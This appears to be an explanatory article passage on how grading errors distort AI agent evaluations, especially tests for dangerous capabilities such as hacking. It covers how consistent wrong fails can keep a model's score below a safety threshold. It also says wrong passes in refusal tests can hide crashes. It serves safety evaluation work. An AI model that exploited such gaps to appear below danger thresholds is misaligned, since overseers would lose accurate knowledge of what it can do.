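A wrong fail makes an agent look less capable than it is, so in an evaluation meant to detect a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, it can make a dangerous agent look safe. OpenAI uses evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

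Suppose a company will add safeguards once an agent completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If *f* is 15% and *g* is 5%, an agent that really completes 55% scores 49%, and the company would not add the safeguards until the true rate reached about 56%.

Repeated attempts protect against random grading errors better than against consistent ones. Evaluators often want to know whether an agent can do something dangerous at all, so one success in ten attempts may be enough to show that it can. If the grader rejected half of all good attempts at random, ten good attempts would produce at least one pass 99.9% of the time. But if the agent uses the same method each time and the test rejects that method, all ten will fail.

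Capable agents are particularly likely to use such methods. On CORE-Bench, the HAL team found that Opus 4.5 often reached the right result by a correct but slightly different technique, and the grader marked it wrong. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities need to know about unexpected methods that work.

According to Anthropic, the METR tasks on which models were failed for stopping at the stated score came from METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The benchmark may therefore have understated what those models could do. Wrong fails lower a model's score, so they could also keep it below a danger threshold, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a case in which this happened.

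Evaluators can reduce the risk by having experts read every failed trial when a score is near the threshold, and by reporting a range. If an agent passes 18 of 40 tasks and the experts dispute four of the fails, its score is between 45% and 55%. The higher figure is prudent to use for a decision about safeguards.

In tests of safe behaviour, such as whether an agent refuses a harmful request, the dangerous error is instead a wrong pass. An agent that crashes before it can act may look the same to the grader as one that understood the request and refused, so experts should read the passes in these tests.
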